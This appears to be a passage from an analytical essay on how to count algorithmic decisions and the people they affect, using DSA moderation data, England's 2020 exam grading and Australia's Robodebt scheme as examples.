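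A task can contain any number of decisions, so a count of tasks can't substitute for a count of decisions. A manager might tell an agent to process all of the day's 200 refund requests, which is one task and 200 decisions about customers. A coding task may involve no decisions about any particular person.

### Count settled cases and record the steps separately

A workable rule is to count each case once, when it is settled, and attach a record of the steps taken to settle it. A case is one question about one person or item, such as whether to grant a loan or pay a claim. It is settled when an outcome takes effect and will stand unless somebody reopens it.

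The record should list the computed outputs, what the human reviewer looked at, whether the outcome followed the output, and who supplied the software. The table shows this record for the car loan and for a typical Cigna denial as ProPublica described it.

| Field | Car loan | Cigna denial |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Should the bank grant this loan? | Should the insurer pay for this test? |
| Settled cases | 1 | 1 |
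| Computed steps | A risk score and an income flag | A mismatch flag |
| What the reviewer looked at | The score, the flag and what the applicant said on the phone | The flagged claim, in a batch, with the patient's file unopened |
| Outcome | Approved after the phone call resolved the flag | Denied, as the flag proposed |

With records like these, a statistician can apply the tests from California, Colorado or the SCHUFA judgment to the same set of cases and publish a figure for each. If the institution stored only a yes or no for "automated", nobody could calculate the other figures later.

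Some boundaries between cases need a convention. A job application that goes through a screening test, an interview and a final vote is one case. If the employer rejects the applicant, the case closes at that stage. An appeal reopens the old case and adds steps to it, so an insurer that denies a claim and reverses the denial on appeal has made one decision. A yearly review of someone's benefits is a new case, because the agency makes a fresh assessment that can change what the person receives.

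Temporary measures are harder to count. When California's unemployment office stopped payments on claims that software had marked as suspicious, claimants went without the money, including many whose claims were legitimate. Yet the office could have described each stop as a step towards a final decision. A hold on money, care or work should therefore count as a settled case from the day it takes effect, even if the institution calls it provisional.

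## What does high-volume automated screening do to a count of decisions?

Even if every institution counted each case once, when it was settled, so that the totals could be added together, the sum would mostly reflect the field with the most cases. That is usually a field where software screens huge numbers of small items.

### The pooled share

The pooled share is the number of algorithmically processed decisions divided by the number of all decisions, with every field added together. Let D₁ be the number of decisions in the first field and a₁ the share of them that involve an algorithm, and so on for the other fields. Then

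pooled share = (D₁a₁ + D₂a₂ + … + Dₙaₙ) / (D₁ + D₂ + … + Dₙ)

In the invented country, lenders decide 1 million loan applications, 60 percent of them with a model, and agencies decide 500,000 benefit claims, 10 percent of them with a model. Models are therefore used in 650,000 of the 1.5 million decisions, or 43 percent. The simple average of 60 and 10 percent is 35 percent. The combined share is higher because there are twice as many loan applications as benefit claims.

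Adding the 500 million card payments, all screened by software, raises the pooled share to 99.8 percent. What lenders and agencies do then hardly affects that share.

| Situation | Pooled share |
|---|---|
| Lending and benefits only | 43.3% |
| Card payments added | 99.83% |
| Card payments added, and humans decide every loan and benefit | 99.70% |
| Card payments added, and models process every loan and benefit | 100% |

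If the country went from using algorithms in no lending or benefits cases to using them in every one, the pooled share would change by no more than 0.3 percentage points.

The pooled algorithmic share can even rise when humans make more of the lending and benefits decisions. If the algorithmic share falls from 60 to 50 percent in lending and from 10 to 5 percent in benefits while the number of card payments doubles, the pooled share rises from 99.83 to 99.90 percent.

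### 3.8 billion statements

The European Union publishes a record of individual decisions large enough to show this effect. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to give users a statement of reasons when they restrict what a user has posted. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the statement tells the user what the platform restricted, on what grounds and in what circumstances. Social networks, online marketplaces and app stores must also send a copy, without personal data, to the Commission's DSA Transparency Database.

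The database comes close to the record of settled cases that the previous section recommended. Each statement covers one moderation action and, as *Record Sufficiency* (2026) notes, names the platform and indicates whether the decision was automated. The statements have no separate field for what a human reviewer looked at.

On 2 September 2026, the front page of the database showed 367 active platforms and 3,804,771,378 statements from the previous 180 days, or about 21 million a day, according to the European Commission. Platforms had labelled 43 percent of the decisions as fully automated. Earlier copies of the database's search page, which also covers six months at a time, show how fast the total was rising.

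| Date in 2026 | Statements in the previous six months |
|---|---|
| 23 June | 2,420,441,145 |
| 19 July | 3,049,059,596 |
| 16 August | 3,654,684,088 |
| 2 September | 3,804,771,378 |

The total grew by 57 percent in ten weeks. It includes human decisions, and a few large platforms can change it substantially on their own, so this growth doesn't show that automated decisions rose by 57 percent. On one page of search results from 16 August, for example, all 50 statements came from Amazon's store or Google Shopping. That page is a tiny and unrepresentative sample, but two of the three most common violations on the front page also concern shopping: unsafe or prohibited products, and missing or misleading information for consumers.

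The 43 percent is also a share of restrictions, not of all moderation decisions. If software checks a post and leaves it up, the platform files nothing. Counting those checks could bring the automated share much closer to 100 percent.

### The effect of Google Shopping

One company can dominate the database. *The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2025) covers the database's first 100 days, up to early January 2024. Google Shopping filed 67.8 percent of the 1.49 billion statements in that period, and the eight largest social media platforms filed 23.8 percent. Without Google Shopping, those eight platforms would account for about 74 percent of the remaining statements, and the database would look like a record of social media moderation instead of product listings.

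*Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof and colleagues, 2024) examined 131 million statements from ten days in November 2023. Google Shopping accounted for 52.2 percent of them, TikTok for 17.1 percent, Amazon for 10.8 percent and Facebook for 9.8 percent. Google Shopping, TikTok, Google Maps and the marketplace AliExpress labelled most or all of their decisions as fully automated. If those four had labelled all their decisions this way and the other platforms none, the fully automated share would have been 72 percent with Google Shopping and 42 percent without it. The true shares differ somewhat, since Facebook and a few others also labelled some decisions as fully automated.

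The front page doesn't break down the 43 percent for 2026 by platform, although users of the Commission's dashboard can filter its data that way. The share for the other platforms depends on two things, Google Shopping's share of all statements, w, and the fully automated share of its own decisions, g:

share for the other platforms = (0.43 − w × g) / (1 − w)

The table shows how much the result could vary. The inputs are invented.

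| Google Shopping's share of statements | Fully automated share at Google Shopping | Fully automated share at the other platforms |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 29% |
| 40% | 100% | 5% |
| 60% | 50% | 33% |
| 60% | 10% | 93% |

If Google Shopping still filed more than half of the statements and labelled them all as fully automated, the overall figure would be above 50 percent. So either its share has fallen or it has changed how it labels its decisions. *From Aggregate Reports to Individual Decisions*, a personal blog post that uses the Commission's monthly data, supports the second explanation. It attributes a large majority of all statements to Google Shopping, almost entirely for product listings removed as out of scope. But it is weak evidence, because it also puts the total at a couple of billion statements a month, about three times the rate implied by the official figure.

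Better data exist for social media. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected all 630 million statements that the same eight platforms filed in the second half of 2025. TikTok labelled 91 percent of its 169 million as fully automated. Facebook and Instagram labelled none that way, X almost none, and Pinterest labelled 99 percent as partially automated. The fully automated share for all eight platforms was between 24 percent, if YouTube, Snapchat and LinkedIn labelled none of their statements that way, and 33 percent, if they labelled all of them that way. Nearly all of the identifiable fully automated decisions came from TikTok, so a single source dominates this figure too.

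### Two official accounts of the same actions

Large platforms also publish transparency reports with totals for each half-year. These reports have had to follow a common format since July 2025, and the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online* dates the first ones in that format to February 2026. This allowed Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci to compare each platform's filings in the database with its report for the same six months.

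The main comparison covers actions that platforms took on their own initiative against breaches of their terms and conditions. The two counts should match.

| Platform | Database (millions) | Platform's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, advertisements | 48.98 | 48.25 |
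| YouTube, users' content | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | none | 20.87 |

Facebook, Instagram and Pinterest each reported a number of actions fairly close to the number they had filed, as did YouTube for advertisements. LinkedIn reported about 27 times as many actions as it had filed, and YouTube reported more than 170 times as many as it had filed for users' content. Advertisements make up 94 percent of YouTube's statements, so a researcher who used the database to study how YouTube treats its users' videos would mostly be studying advertisements.

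Adding the rows together hides most of this. The database has about 625 million of these actions and the reports have about 794 million, 27 percent more. TikTok alone accounts for over half of the difference. LinkedIn, despite its huge discrepancy, accounts for about 2 percent, so fully correcting its filings would barely change the total.

Neither the database nor the companies' own reports are reliably more complete. Snapchat filed 1,755,538 statements in the database for actions that followed a notice of illegal content from an ordinary user or organisation, but reported only 2,961 such actions. X reported 388,095 and filed no statements in that category. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci suspect that some companies prepare their database records and reports through partly separate processes and interpret the rules differently in each. They rated X's database records the worst of the eight platforms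 and its reports among the best.

Late filing also affects the count in a given period, because a rise in new statements can mean that a platform is catching up on old decisions. X filed almost nothing in the first 56 days of the half-year, and its median delay between a decision and the statement was 30.9 days. TikTok filed nothing on 36 days.

### Conflicting labels for automation

The labels may differ even where the two counts agree. The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide for platforms that file statements, requires them to choose "fully automated", "partially automated" or "not automated", but doesn't define these terms.

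Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, reports extensive automated moderation but labelled no statements from either platform in the database as fully automated. When Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci counted "partially automated" statements as fully automated, Facebook's share came close to the share of solely automated actions in its report. This suggests that Meta labels the same kind of action differently in the database and the report. It may call a decision partially automated if people wrote the policy or can review the result later, but that is only a guess.

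X's labels are harder to explain. Papaevangelou and Votta (2025) write in *Trading nuance for scale?* that X labelled all its moderation as manual in the database while its transparency reports mentioned automated tools. They call X's data unreliable. In 2025, X still labelled practically all its statements as not automated, and it dated the decisions to the day the content appeared. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci find this implausible. Nearly all the statements also describe the content as synthetic media, which is another reason to doubt them.

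For YouTube's advertisements, the two accounts give almost the same number of actions but very different figures for how many were automated. On the researchers' statistical scale, the gap is equivalent to one account giving 16 percent and the other 84 percent.

These labels can change the overall result as much as a real change in moderation would. Pinterest filed 169 million statements in the half-year, 27 percent of the total for the eight platforms, and labelled nearly all of them partially automated. Its reports, however, give a very high level of solely automated moderation. If Pinterest labelled those statements fully automated in the database, the fully automated share for the eight platforms would rise by about 27 percentage points without any change in how Pinterest makes decisions.

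### Separate figures for each field

The simplest remedy is to publish a separate figure for each type of decision. In the invented country, these would be 60 percent for lending, 10 percent for benefits and 100 percent for card payments. A change in lending would then be visible however many card payments there were.

In 2020, Sweden's National Audit Office audited automated decision-making at state agencies, examining parental benefit, driving licence permits and individuals' yearly income tax. A combined count of these decisions would consist mostly of tax assessments, because most adults have one every year, whereas few apply for a licence or have young children. Even a separate count for tax wouldn't show how much there was to decide in each case. If an employer has reported someone's whole income and there is nothing to dispute, software settles the case by adding up the reported figures.

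Reporting separate figures for each field still requires a rule for what counts as a field. "Online moderation" would be too broad for the DSA data, since it combines product listings with political speech. Separating marketplaces from social media would help, but YouTube's decisions about advertisements would still obscure its decisions about videos. Publishing the number of decisions alongside each share lets readers combine fields later, which they can't do with percentages alone.

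A statistician could average the shares to get a single number, but the average depends on how many fields there are. With two fields, lending and benefits, it is 35 percent. If the statistician splits benefits into housing, disability and child benefits, each with a share of 10 percent, the average falls to 22.5 percent, even though the decisions are the same.

Another option is to fix the weights, as statisticians do when they measure prices with an unchanging basket of goods. A doubling of card payments would then no longer raise the result. But if the weights are based on the original number of decisions, card payments still have almost all the weight. Any other choice of weights is a judgement about how much each field matters, and the statistician should say so when publishing it.

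### A threshold for consequence

A second remedy is to count only consequential decisions, those that materially affect someone's access to work, credit, housing, care, benefits or liberty. This would exclude most card payments and return the pooled share in the invented country to about 43 percent.

Some payments do matter that much. Suppose the system wrongly blocks one payment in 10,000, and each block leaves someone unable to pay rent or buy medicine. That makes 50,000 consequential decisions a year, as many as the benefit agencies make with their models. Including them raises the pooled share from 43 to 45 percent. But the count then includes only the payments that went badly, while for loans it includes both approvals and refusals. A threshold based on the type of decision avoids this inconsistency, but it requires counting either all 500 million payments or none of them.

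The DSA database has fields that could help set a threshold. Platforms must specify whether they restricted the visibility of a post, stopped payments to the user, suspended the service or suspended the account. Losing an account through which someone earns a living is more serious than having one product listing removed. The guide also has a field for whether an account is private or belongs to a business, but platforms can leave it blank.

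A rule that counted every statement about accounts would still produce a very large total. More than 75 percent of Meta's statements in late 2025 concerned accounts, at least 178 million in six months. Facebook and Instagram each have fewer than 300 million monthly users in the EU, so most of these statements are unlikely to describe ordinary people losing accounts they relied on. Many may concern fake accounts. The field for account restrictions doesn't show whether an account was fake or was a shop's only sales channel, so someone would have to look at individual cases to find out.

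A threshold is useful, but it should come with a count of the decisions it excludes. Otherwise, a slow rise in minor restrictions could go unnoticed, and a seller who loses 1,000 listings one at a time might never appear in the count.

### Sampling

Nobody can examine billions of decisions individually, but a random sample can give a good estimate of how many involved an algorithm and what people contributed. An inspector has to sample each field separately, because 1,000 decisions drawn at random from all 501.5 million in the invented country would include about 997 card payments, two loan applications and one benefit claim.

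A sample of 1,000 cases from each field would give her a usable estimate for all three. Her estimate for lending would usually fall within 3 percentage points of the true 60 percent, and her estimate for benefits within 2 points of the true 10 percent. These margins depend on the sample size and hardly at all on the size of the field, so sampling 500 million payments takes no more work than sampling 500,000 benefit claims.

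A large sample can still mislead if it isn't random. The ten days that Kaushal and colleagues studied fall within the 100 days that Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied. Google Shopping accounted for 52.2 percent of the 131 million statements in the shorter period, but 67.8 percent of those in the longer one. Platforms file unevenly, so any ten consecutive days can be unusual. YouTube, for example, had a two-day surge in filings in November 2025.

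For the DSA data, sampling would be most useful for checking the labels. Each statement has an identifier unique within the platform. A regulator could draw 1,000 of Pinterest's "partially automated" statements, send Pinterest the identifiers and ask for the log of each case. If the logs showed that nobody had opened the item in 900 cases, the label would be wrong for most purposes. The regulator would need to ask reasonably soon, because the Commission removes its daily files from public download after 18 months and leaves only summary statistics available.

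Sampling can make the 60, 10 and 100 percent figures more accurate, but whoever combines them must still decide how much weight to give each field.

### Workload and mistakes

Despite these problems, we can use a decision count to answer questions that a list of systems or a count of people can't, such as whether human review is feasible. If a person spent 30 seconds on each of the 21 million statements filed every day, the work would take about 176,000 hours a day, or 22,000 people working eight hours a day without a day off.

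Researchers can use the same arithmetic to check a company's claims about its reviewers. Papaevangelou and Votta counted about 107 million statements from Facebook and Instagram in the four months to late January 2024. Meta's reports for the preceding months listed 1,362 moderators, shared by the two platforms. To handle every case, each moderator would have had to restrict about 640 items a day, with no days off. That leaves 45 seconds per item in an eight-hour shift, and no time to review anything they decided to leave up. So moderators may have glanced at many of these cases, but they can't have considered most of them carefully. The staffing figures are Meta's own, and companies count moderators in different ways.

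Multiplying a decision count by an error rate also gives an estimate of the number of mistakes. TikTok reports that 97.6 percent of the content its automated systems flag breaks the rules, which implies an error rate of 2.4 percent. It labelled about 154 million statements in the second half of 2025 as fully automated. If the error rate applies to all of them, TikTok wrongly restricted about 3.7 million items in six months. The estimate rises to 5.6 million if we use the larger number of actions in its transparency report and assume the same share was automated. A register would have the same entry for TikTok's moderation system even if the system made ten times as many mistakes.

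## How many people are affected, and what does that number hide?

If TikTok's software wrongly restricted 3.7 million items in six months, the mistakes could have affected 3.7 million people once each, or 37,000 people 100 times each. The DSA database can't show which is closer to the truth, because platforms remove personal data from the statements they file.

A person-decision is one decision about one person, so someone who loses 100 posts accounts for 100 person-decisions. To count affected people, a statistician has to recognise when two records concern the same person. The two counts can differ greatly, since Workday's 1.1 billion rejected applications came from far fewer applicants.

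### Why totals from different systems can't be added

In the invented country, the vendor's model scored loan applications from 200,000 people, and benefit agencies used models in decisions about 50,000 people. Some people may be in both groups, so without more information we can only say that the models affected between 200,000 people (if all the benefit claimants also applied for one of those loans) and 250,000 (if none did).

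For any number of groups, the number of distinct people is at least the size of the largest group and at most the sum of all the group sizes, or the whole population if that is smaller. The card system screens payments by 900,000 people, so the card, lending and benefits systems together affect between 900,000 people and the country's 1 million adults.

These bounds can be too wide to be useful. If 20 systems each reach 50,000 of a country's one million adults, together they could reach anywhere from 5 percent of adults, if they all reach the same people, to all of them, if no one is reached twice.

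Assuming that the groups overlap only by chance would narrow the range. Benefit claimants whose cases went through a model are 5 percent of adults, so they would also be 5 percent of the 200,000 loan applicants, or 10,000 people. The combined total would then be 240,000. But it would be lower if people who are short of money are more likely to both claim benefits and apply for loans, and higher if people on benefits don't apply for loans because they expect a refusal.

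To better estimate how many people are affected, lenders and agencies would have to match their files by name or national identity number, which many people would reasonably object to. A survey is less intrusive, but applicants often don't know whether software scored them. Researchers could ask people where they applied and then ask those institutions whether they used a model.

### When almost everyone is already included

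Suppose every adult faces 20 decisions a year, and each decision has an independent 10 percent chance of involving an algorithm. The chance that none of the 20 involves one is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, so 88 percent of people meet at least one. In general, if p is the share of decisions that involve an algorithm and n is the number of decisions per person, the share of people reached is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

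| Decisions that involve an algorithm | People with at least one | People with five or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 64% | 0.3% |
| 10% | 88% | 4% |
| 20% | 99% | 37% |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 99% |

When the share of decisions made by algorithms rises from 10 to 50 percent, the share of people with at least one algorithmic decision rises by only 12 percentage points. After that it cannot rise further, even if algorithms take over all the remaining decisions. This measure is therefore uninformative at the bottom of the table but very sensitive at the top, where a rise from 1 to 5 percent of decisions increases it from 18 to 64 percent of people.

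A higher threshold delays the problem. The share of people with five or more algorithmic decisions rises from 4 to 99 percent over the range where the simple count of affected people barely changes. But that share also reaches its limit eventually, so it is better to publish how many people had no algorithmic decisions, one, two and so on.

The calculation assumes that algorithms are spread evenly over people's lives. But the same 10 percent of decisions could come from a tenth of the population having algorithms involved in all 20 of their decisions while everyone else has none, in which case only 10 percent of people would be affected. If everyone instead had exactly two such decisions, 100 percent would be affected. The share of decisions is the same in both cases, so it can't show on its own how many people are affected.

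The share of people affected also depends on the length of the period. With five decisions in a quarter, 41 percent of people meet at least one algorithm, compared with 88 percent over the year. Adding the four quarterly figures would give 164 percent, because most people counted in one quarter are counted again in another.

### Sampling decisions is not sampling people

The 200,000 loan applicants made an average of three applications each. Suppose 150,000 of them applied once and 50,000 applied nine times, which gives the same total of 600,000 applications. An inspector who draws 1,000 applications at random will get about 750 from the people who applied nine times, although they are only a quarter of the applicants.

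If she asks the person behind each application how often they applied, the answers will average seven. The actual average per person is three, and sampling by application adds the variance divided by that average, 12/3 = 4. The more unequally applications are spread across people, the more her sample overstates the average.

Lenders probably keep refusing the people who apply nine times, so the sample can also give a wrong impression of how applicants fare. Suppose everyone who applied once got the loan, and everyone who applied nine times got eight refusals and then a loan. Lenders refused two-thirds of all applications, yet every applicant ended up with a loan. The refusal rate could be the same if many people were rejected by every lender.

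The inspector can correct for this by weighting each application by 1 divided by the number of applications that person made. The 250 applications from people who applied once still count as 250, and the 750 from people who applied nine times count as 750/9, or about 83. The weighted total is about 333, so people who applied once make up 250/333, or 75 percent, of applicants, which is the correct share. She can also estimate the number of applicants by multiplying the 600,000 applications by 333/1,000, which gives about 200,000. But she needs to know how many applications each person made in total, and a single lender has records only of the applications it received.

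### England's exam grades in 2020

Some official statistics report both units. In 2020, the British government cancelled A levels and other exams because of the pandemic. Most students in England take A levels at 18, usually in three subjects. Teachers submitted the grade they expected for each student and ranked the students within each grade. Exam boards then used a statistical method that kept the ranking but adjusted each school's grades in each subject to fit the school's past results and the students' earlier attainment.

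Students received these calculated grades on 13 August. Four days later, after a public outcry, the exams regulator Ofqual told the boards to award the teacher's grade wherever it was higher.

Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) covers 718,276 A-level entries, where an entry is one student taking one subject. The method lowered the grade for 39.1 percent of entries, but 184,406 of the 274,566 students (67 percent) had at least one grade lowered. A newspaper could accurately report that the method lowered a minority of grades or that it marked down a majority of students.

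In *Grading gaps in summer 2020*, Noden, Rutherford and colleagues (2021) studied the 18-year-olds separately and found almost the same figures, 39 percent of entries and 68 percent of students. They also published how many students had one grade lowered, how many had two, and so on. The last column multiplies the number of students by the number of lowered grades per student.

| Grades lowered per student | Students | Lowered grades in total |
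|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78,470 | 0 |
| 1 | 95,580 | 95,580 |
| 2 | 55,730 | 111,460 |
| 3 | 16,100 | 48,300 |
| 4 | 220 | 880 |

Students with two or more lowered grades made up 43 percent of affected students but received 63 percent of the lowered grades. A random sample of lowered grades would have over-represented these students, just as the inspector met too many people with nine loan applications.

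If the method had lowered each grade independently, a student with the average of 2.67 A levels would have had about a 73 percent chance of at least one lowered grade. The actual figure was 68 percent, partly because some students took only one or two subjects. The rest of the difference suggests that lowered grades were somewhat concentrated among the same students, perhaps because the method did not adjust grades in the smallest classes, so a student at a small school could be unaffected in every subject.

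Even the regulator, Ofqual, confused entries with students. It wrote that the calculated grade matched the teacher's for the majority of students, but the figure it gave, 58.7 percent, is the share of entries. Only 30 percent of students had every grade unchanged. Ofqual misreported this as 15 percent in the text beside the relevant table, swapping it with the share of students whose grades all changed. In another table, it labelled the 718,276 entries "Number of candidates", although there were 2.6 times as many entries as students.

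Noden and his co-authors also misstate the number of entries as 457,420. Their own table of grades adds up to about 657,410, and Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020) gives 658,000 for the same age group. The lowered grades in the table above add up to 256,220, which is 39 percent of 657,410, as the researchers report, but 56 percent of 457,420.

How many students the algorithm affected also depends on what "affected" means. About 5 percent of entries came from classes too small for the method, so nearly every student had at least one grade calculated with it. Two-thirds had a grade lowered. For 10.3 percent of the 18-year-olds, the calculated grades were at least three grades lower in total than the teachers' grades. After the reversal on 17 August, the calculated grade still determined the result in only 15,939 entries, where it was higher than the teacher's. These figures don't show which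 students lost most, because a student can lose a university place over a single grade.

### Robodebt

Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Australian government used an automated system called Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. The system took a person's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight while on benefits.

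This goes wrong for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a man earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses his job and claims benefits in the second half. He correctly reports no income while on benefits, but the system spreads his earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, and calculates that he was overpaid. If he can't supply enough information to explain the difference, he gets a debt. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a government analysis from 2014, before the scheme began, in which just over 95 percent of the debts calculated by averaging differed from those that staff worked out by hand.

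In May 2020, the responsible minister, Stuart Robert, announced refunds. nestegg, an Australian personal finance site, reports his figures as 470,000 debts affecting 373,000 people. That is an average of 1.26 debts per person, so at most 97,000 people had more than one. Australian Times gave the number of debts as the number of people when it wrote that the refunds would go to "all 470,000 Australians" with such debts.

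*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved a settlement with people affected by the scheme, gives several more counts of people. They fit together as follows. The 52,000 is calculated from the court's other totals.

| Group | People |
|---|---|
| Had an unlawful debt based on averaging, but paid nothing | 52,000 |
| Had an unlawful debt based on averaging, and paid some or all of it | 381,000 |
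| Had the debt recalculated from other evidence, and had paid more than they owed | 13,000 |
| Had a debt based on payslips or similar evidence, and received no compensation | 202,000 |
| Everyone covered by the lawsuit | 648,000 |

The first two rows add up to the 433,000 people against whom the government unlawfully claimed debts. Robert's 373,000 is closer to the 381,000 who paid. The New Daily (2020) reported that 373,000 people would receive refunds, so his figure probably left out people who were issued a debt but never paid. If his 470,000 debts included theirs, the average of 1.26 debts per person is too high, and dividing by 433,000 instead gives 1.09.

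When a royal commission reported on the scheme in July 2023, the Australian Prime Minister's statement, *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, referred to "more than 500,000 victims". The New Daily (2023) reported that Bill Shorten, the minister then responsible, put the number at 433,000. The higher figure matches none of the court's totals.

The 202,000 people in the fourth row are the hardest to classify. The court thought their claims weak because the government had worked out their debts from accurate information. But many had supplied that information in response to a letter from the system stating that their income didn't match the tax records. The letter prompted them to act, just as the flag in the car loan example prompted the underwriter to phone the applicant. These people count as affected under the broad definition of algorithmic involvement. So do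 people who answered the letter and turned out to owe nothing, but the lawsuit's categories don't cover them. The system therefore probably affected more than 648,000 people.

A second settlement in 2026 added A$475 million in compensation. Some people had more than one debt and could fall into several categories. The scheme that Beach (2026) approved in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* therefore requires the administrator to assign each person to the category that pays most, which also ensures that each person counts only once.

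*Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (Garbutt-Young) reports that about 125,000 people registered as claimants. That is less than a fifth of the 648,000, but it includes only those who came forward, not everyone who suffered. The lead applicant, Katherine Prygodicz, had been chased twice for a debt of more than A$14,000. A count of people includes her once, the same as someone who received a single letter about A$50, although a count of payment demands would include her at least twice.

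### The applicant, the household and the person never shown an offer

The 2026 settlement also extended compensation to people who never had a debt themselves. If a Robodebt materially contributed to someone's death, people close to them who developed a recognised psychiatric illness as a result can now claim. Justice Beach said there were many documented deaths connected to the scheme. These relatives and partners are not among the 433,000, although some of them suffered more than most people who are.

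A count of affected people usually includes only the person whose name is on the file. But if an agency stops a mother's benefits, her children lose the money too. If the 50,000 claimants in the invented country lived with an average of 1.5 other people, the decisions would affect up to 125,000 people. The number would be lower if some claimants shared a home, so counting household members brings back the problem of overlap. Joint applications also complicate the count, because a couple who apply for a mortgage together are two applicants with one decision.

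A wider count isn't always better. Almost every decision indirectly affects other people, such as a claimant's landlord or the owner of the shop where the claimant buys food, so a statistician has to set a limit. It makes sense for the main figure to count only the people the decisions are about, with a separate figure for dependants where money or housing is at stake. Combining the two would make benefits look more automated than lending merely because claimants have more children than borrowers.

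People who never see an offer are harder to include. Suppose a bank's software chooses 100,000 of a country's one million adults to receive an advertisement for a cheap loan. It has also passed over the other 900,000, who don't know that the loan exists and can't complain or appeal. A count of loan applicants omits them all. Counting all of them as affected would be accurate in a way, but then a single advertising campaign would bring the count to every adult in the country.

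Knowing whether software passes over the same people every time would be more useful than knowing how many people it affects. Someone who misses one advertisement loses very little, but someone who is never selected to see any job, flat or loan offer loses a lot without being refused anything. Only the companies that select the audiences have the records needed to identify these people.

### YouTube's 47 million users in the Netherlands

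Even when the definition is settled, counting each person once can be difficult. Under the Digital Services Act, an online platform with at least 45 million monthly active recipients in the European Union counts as a very large platform and has extra duties. A recipient is a person or company that has asked the platform to host something or has seen something hosted there. Platforms should count each recipient once, even one who uses both the website and the app, and should leave out bots.

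The platforms produce these figures themselves and must update them every six months, though the European Commission may also use other sources. Trujillo and colleagues found that YouTube reported 47 million monthly active recipients in the Netherlands for the second half of 2025, although the country has 18 million residents. The Dutch figure alone would have put YouTube over the threshold for the whole European Union.

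Companies and tourists can be recipients too, so the researchers added a generous allowance of 8.5 million enterprises and 2 million foreign visitors a month to the population. YouTube's figure was still 1.65 times the total.

Google, which owns YouTube, blamed a lack of precise guidance from the Commission and said that privacy protections limit its ability to recognise the same person on different devices. Someone who watches on a phone, laptop and television could therefore count as three recipients. But Google also said that its figures covered signed-in users, whom it should find easier to recognise. It accepted that the number of recipients shouldn't generally exceed a country's population plus its number of active enterprises, but its Dutch figure clearly did.

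The DSA doesn't require platforms to track individuals, but a platform that tracks people less will count them less accurately. Shared accounts can also cause undercounting, since a family of four that watches television through one account may appear as one recipient. Overcounts and undercounts could partly cancel in a national total, but nobody could tell from the total alone.

The number of active recipients is also of limited use as a count of people affected by moderation. It includes people who only watch videos, and the platform may never have restricted anything of theirs. They do see what the platform's software recommends, so the number is closer to a count of people affected by recommendations. Finding out how many people had posts removed requires a different count, which the DSA database can't supply.

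### Reach, and who bears the effects

Counting people keeps one very busy system from obscuring the others. In the invented country, the card system processes 833 times as many decisions as the lenders' model but reaches only 4.5 times as many people. Lending therefore remains visible in a table of people reached, though it almost disappears in the pooled total of decisions.

A government also needs a count of people when it has to put something right. Australia had to find the individuals it owed money to, and it couldn't work out how many refunds to arrange from the number of debts. In England, 39 percent of grades were lowered, but about two-thirds of students had at least one lowered grade. The share of students was a much better guide to how many families would be angry on results day.

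Records about people can also show which groups are most affected. Noden and colleagues examined which students were most likely to receive calculated grades at least three grades lower in total than their teachers' grades. After adjusting for school and subject, they found no evidence that poorer students or those with special educational needs were more at risk. Girls were slightly more at risk than boys, and Asian students slightly more than white students, but the differences were little more than one percentage point.

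This is reassuring about the method's treatment of individuals within a school, but the comparison provides less evidence about differences between schools, because the researchers deliberately removed those differences. The comparison also depended on matching exam results to a national database of pupils, and 16.8 percent of the students had no match. The researchers lacked personal details for more than 40 percent of students at independent schools and sixth-form colleges.

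## Which unit suits an indicator of human influence?

In August 2020, an algorithm was involved in about 95 percent of England's A-level results, and within four days a public outcry overturned the grades it had lowered. Australia's Robodebt scheme was involved in every debt it raised, and the government kept it running for more than four years. A measure of algorithmic involvement would be close to its maximum in both cases, although people had much more influence over the grades than over the debts.

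For an indicator, human influence can mean that the outcome of a decision would change if the people concerned, or officials accountable to them, wanted otherwise. One person can have this influence alone, like the car-loan applicant who explained her second job and got the loan, or people can have it together, like the students who protested about their grades. The definition doesn't require everyone to get what they ask for. A lender may refuse a risky applicant, as long as better evidence or a change in the law would have changed the answer.

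Other definitions are broader. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) treats human power as the ability to achieve a wide variety of goals, and *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes humanity's control as a collective capacity to set and reset its goals. These may be closer to what people care about, but a statistician can't look them up in a case file, whereas an inspector can at least test whether a particular refusal could have turned out differently.

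### What recent proposals would count

Kulveit and colleagues propose measures of human influence over the economy, culture and politics. The unit changes from one measure to the next.

| Proposed measure | Unit | What someone must settle first |
|---|---|---|
| Share of major corporate decisions that AI primarily makes | Decisions | Which decisions are major, and what "primarily" means |
| Scale of unsupervised spending by AI | Money | How much approval counts as supervision |
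| Share of widely consumed content that people mainly created | Items of content | Whether a video with a million viewers counts once |
| Prevalence of personal relationships with AI | People | How much contact makes a relationship |
| Complexity of legislation | Legal texts | How to score complexity |

The measure of corporate decisions comes closest to the definition above, but it depends heavily on what "major" means. Suppose a company's directors plan a merger without any AI, while the company uses AI to screen 10,000 job applicants. The AI share of major decisions may be zero if "major" means important to the company, but it is nearly 100 percent if the word means important to the person concerned. An indicator of people's influence over decisions about their own lives should use the second meaning, as the threshold for a consequential decision does.

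Some proposals don't count decisions. *The Agentic Economy* (2026), for example, relies on figures such as AI investment, firms' adoption of AI and shifts in the labour market. These may show that economic activity is moving towards machines, but they can't show who decides a case or whether anyone could have changed the result.

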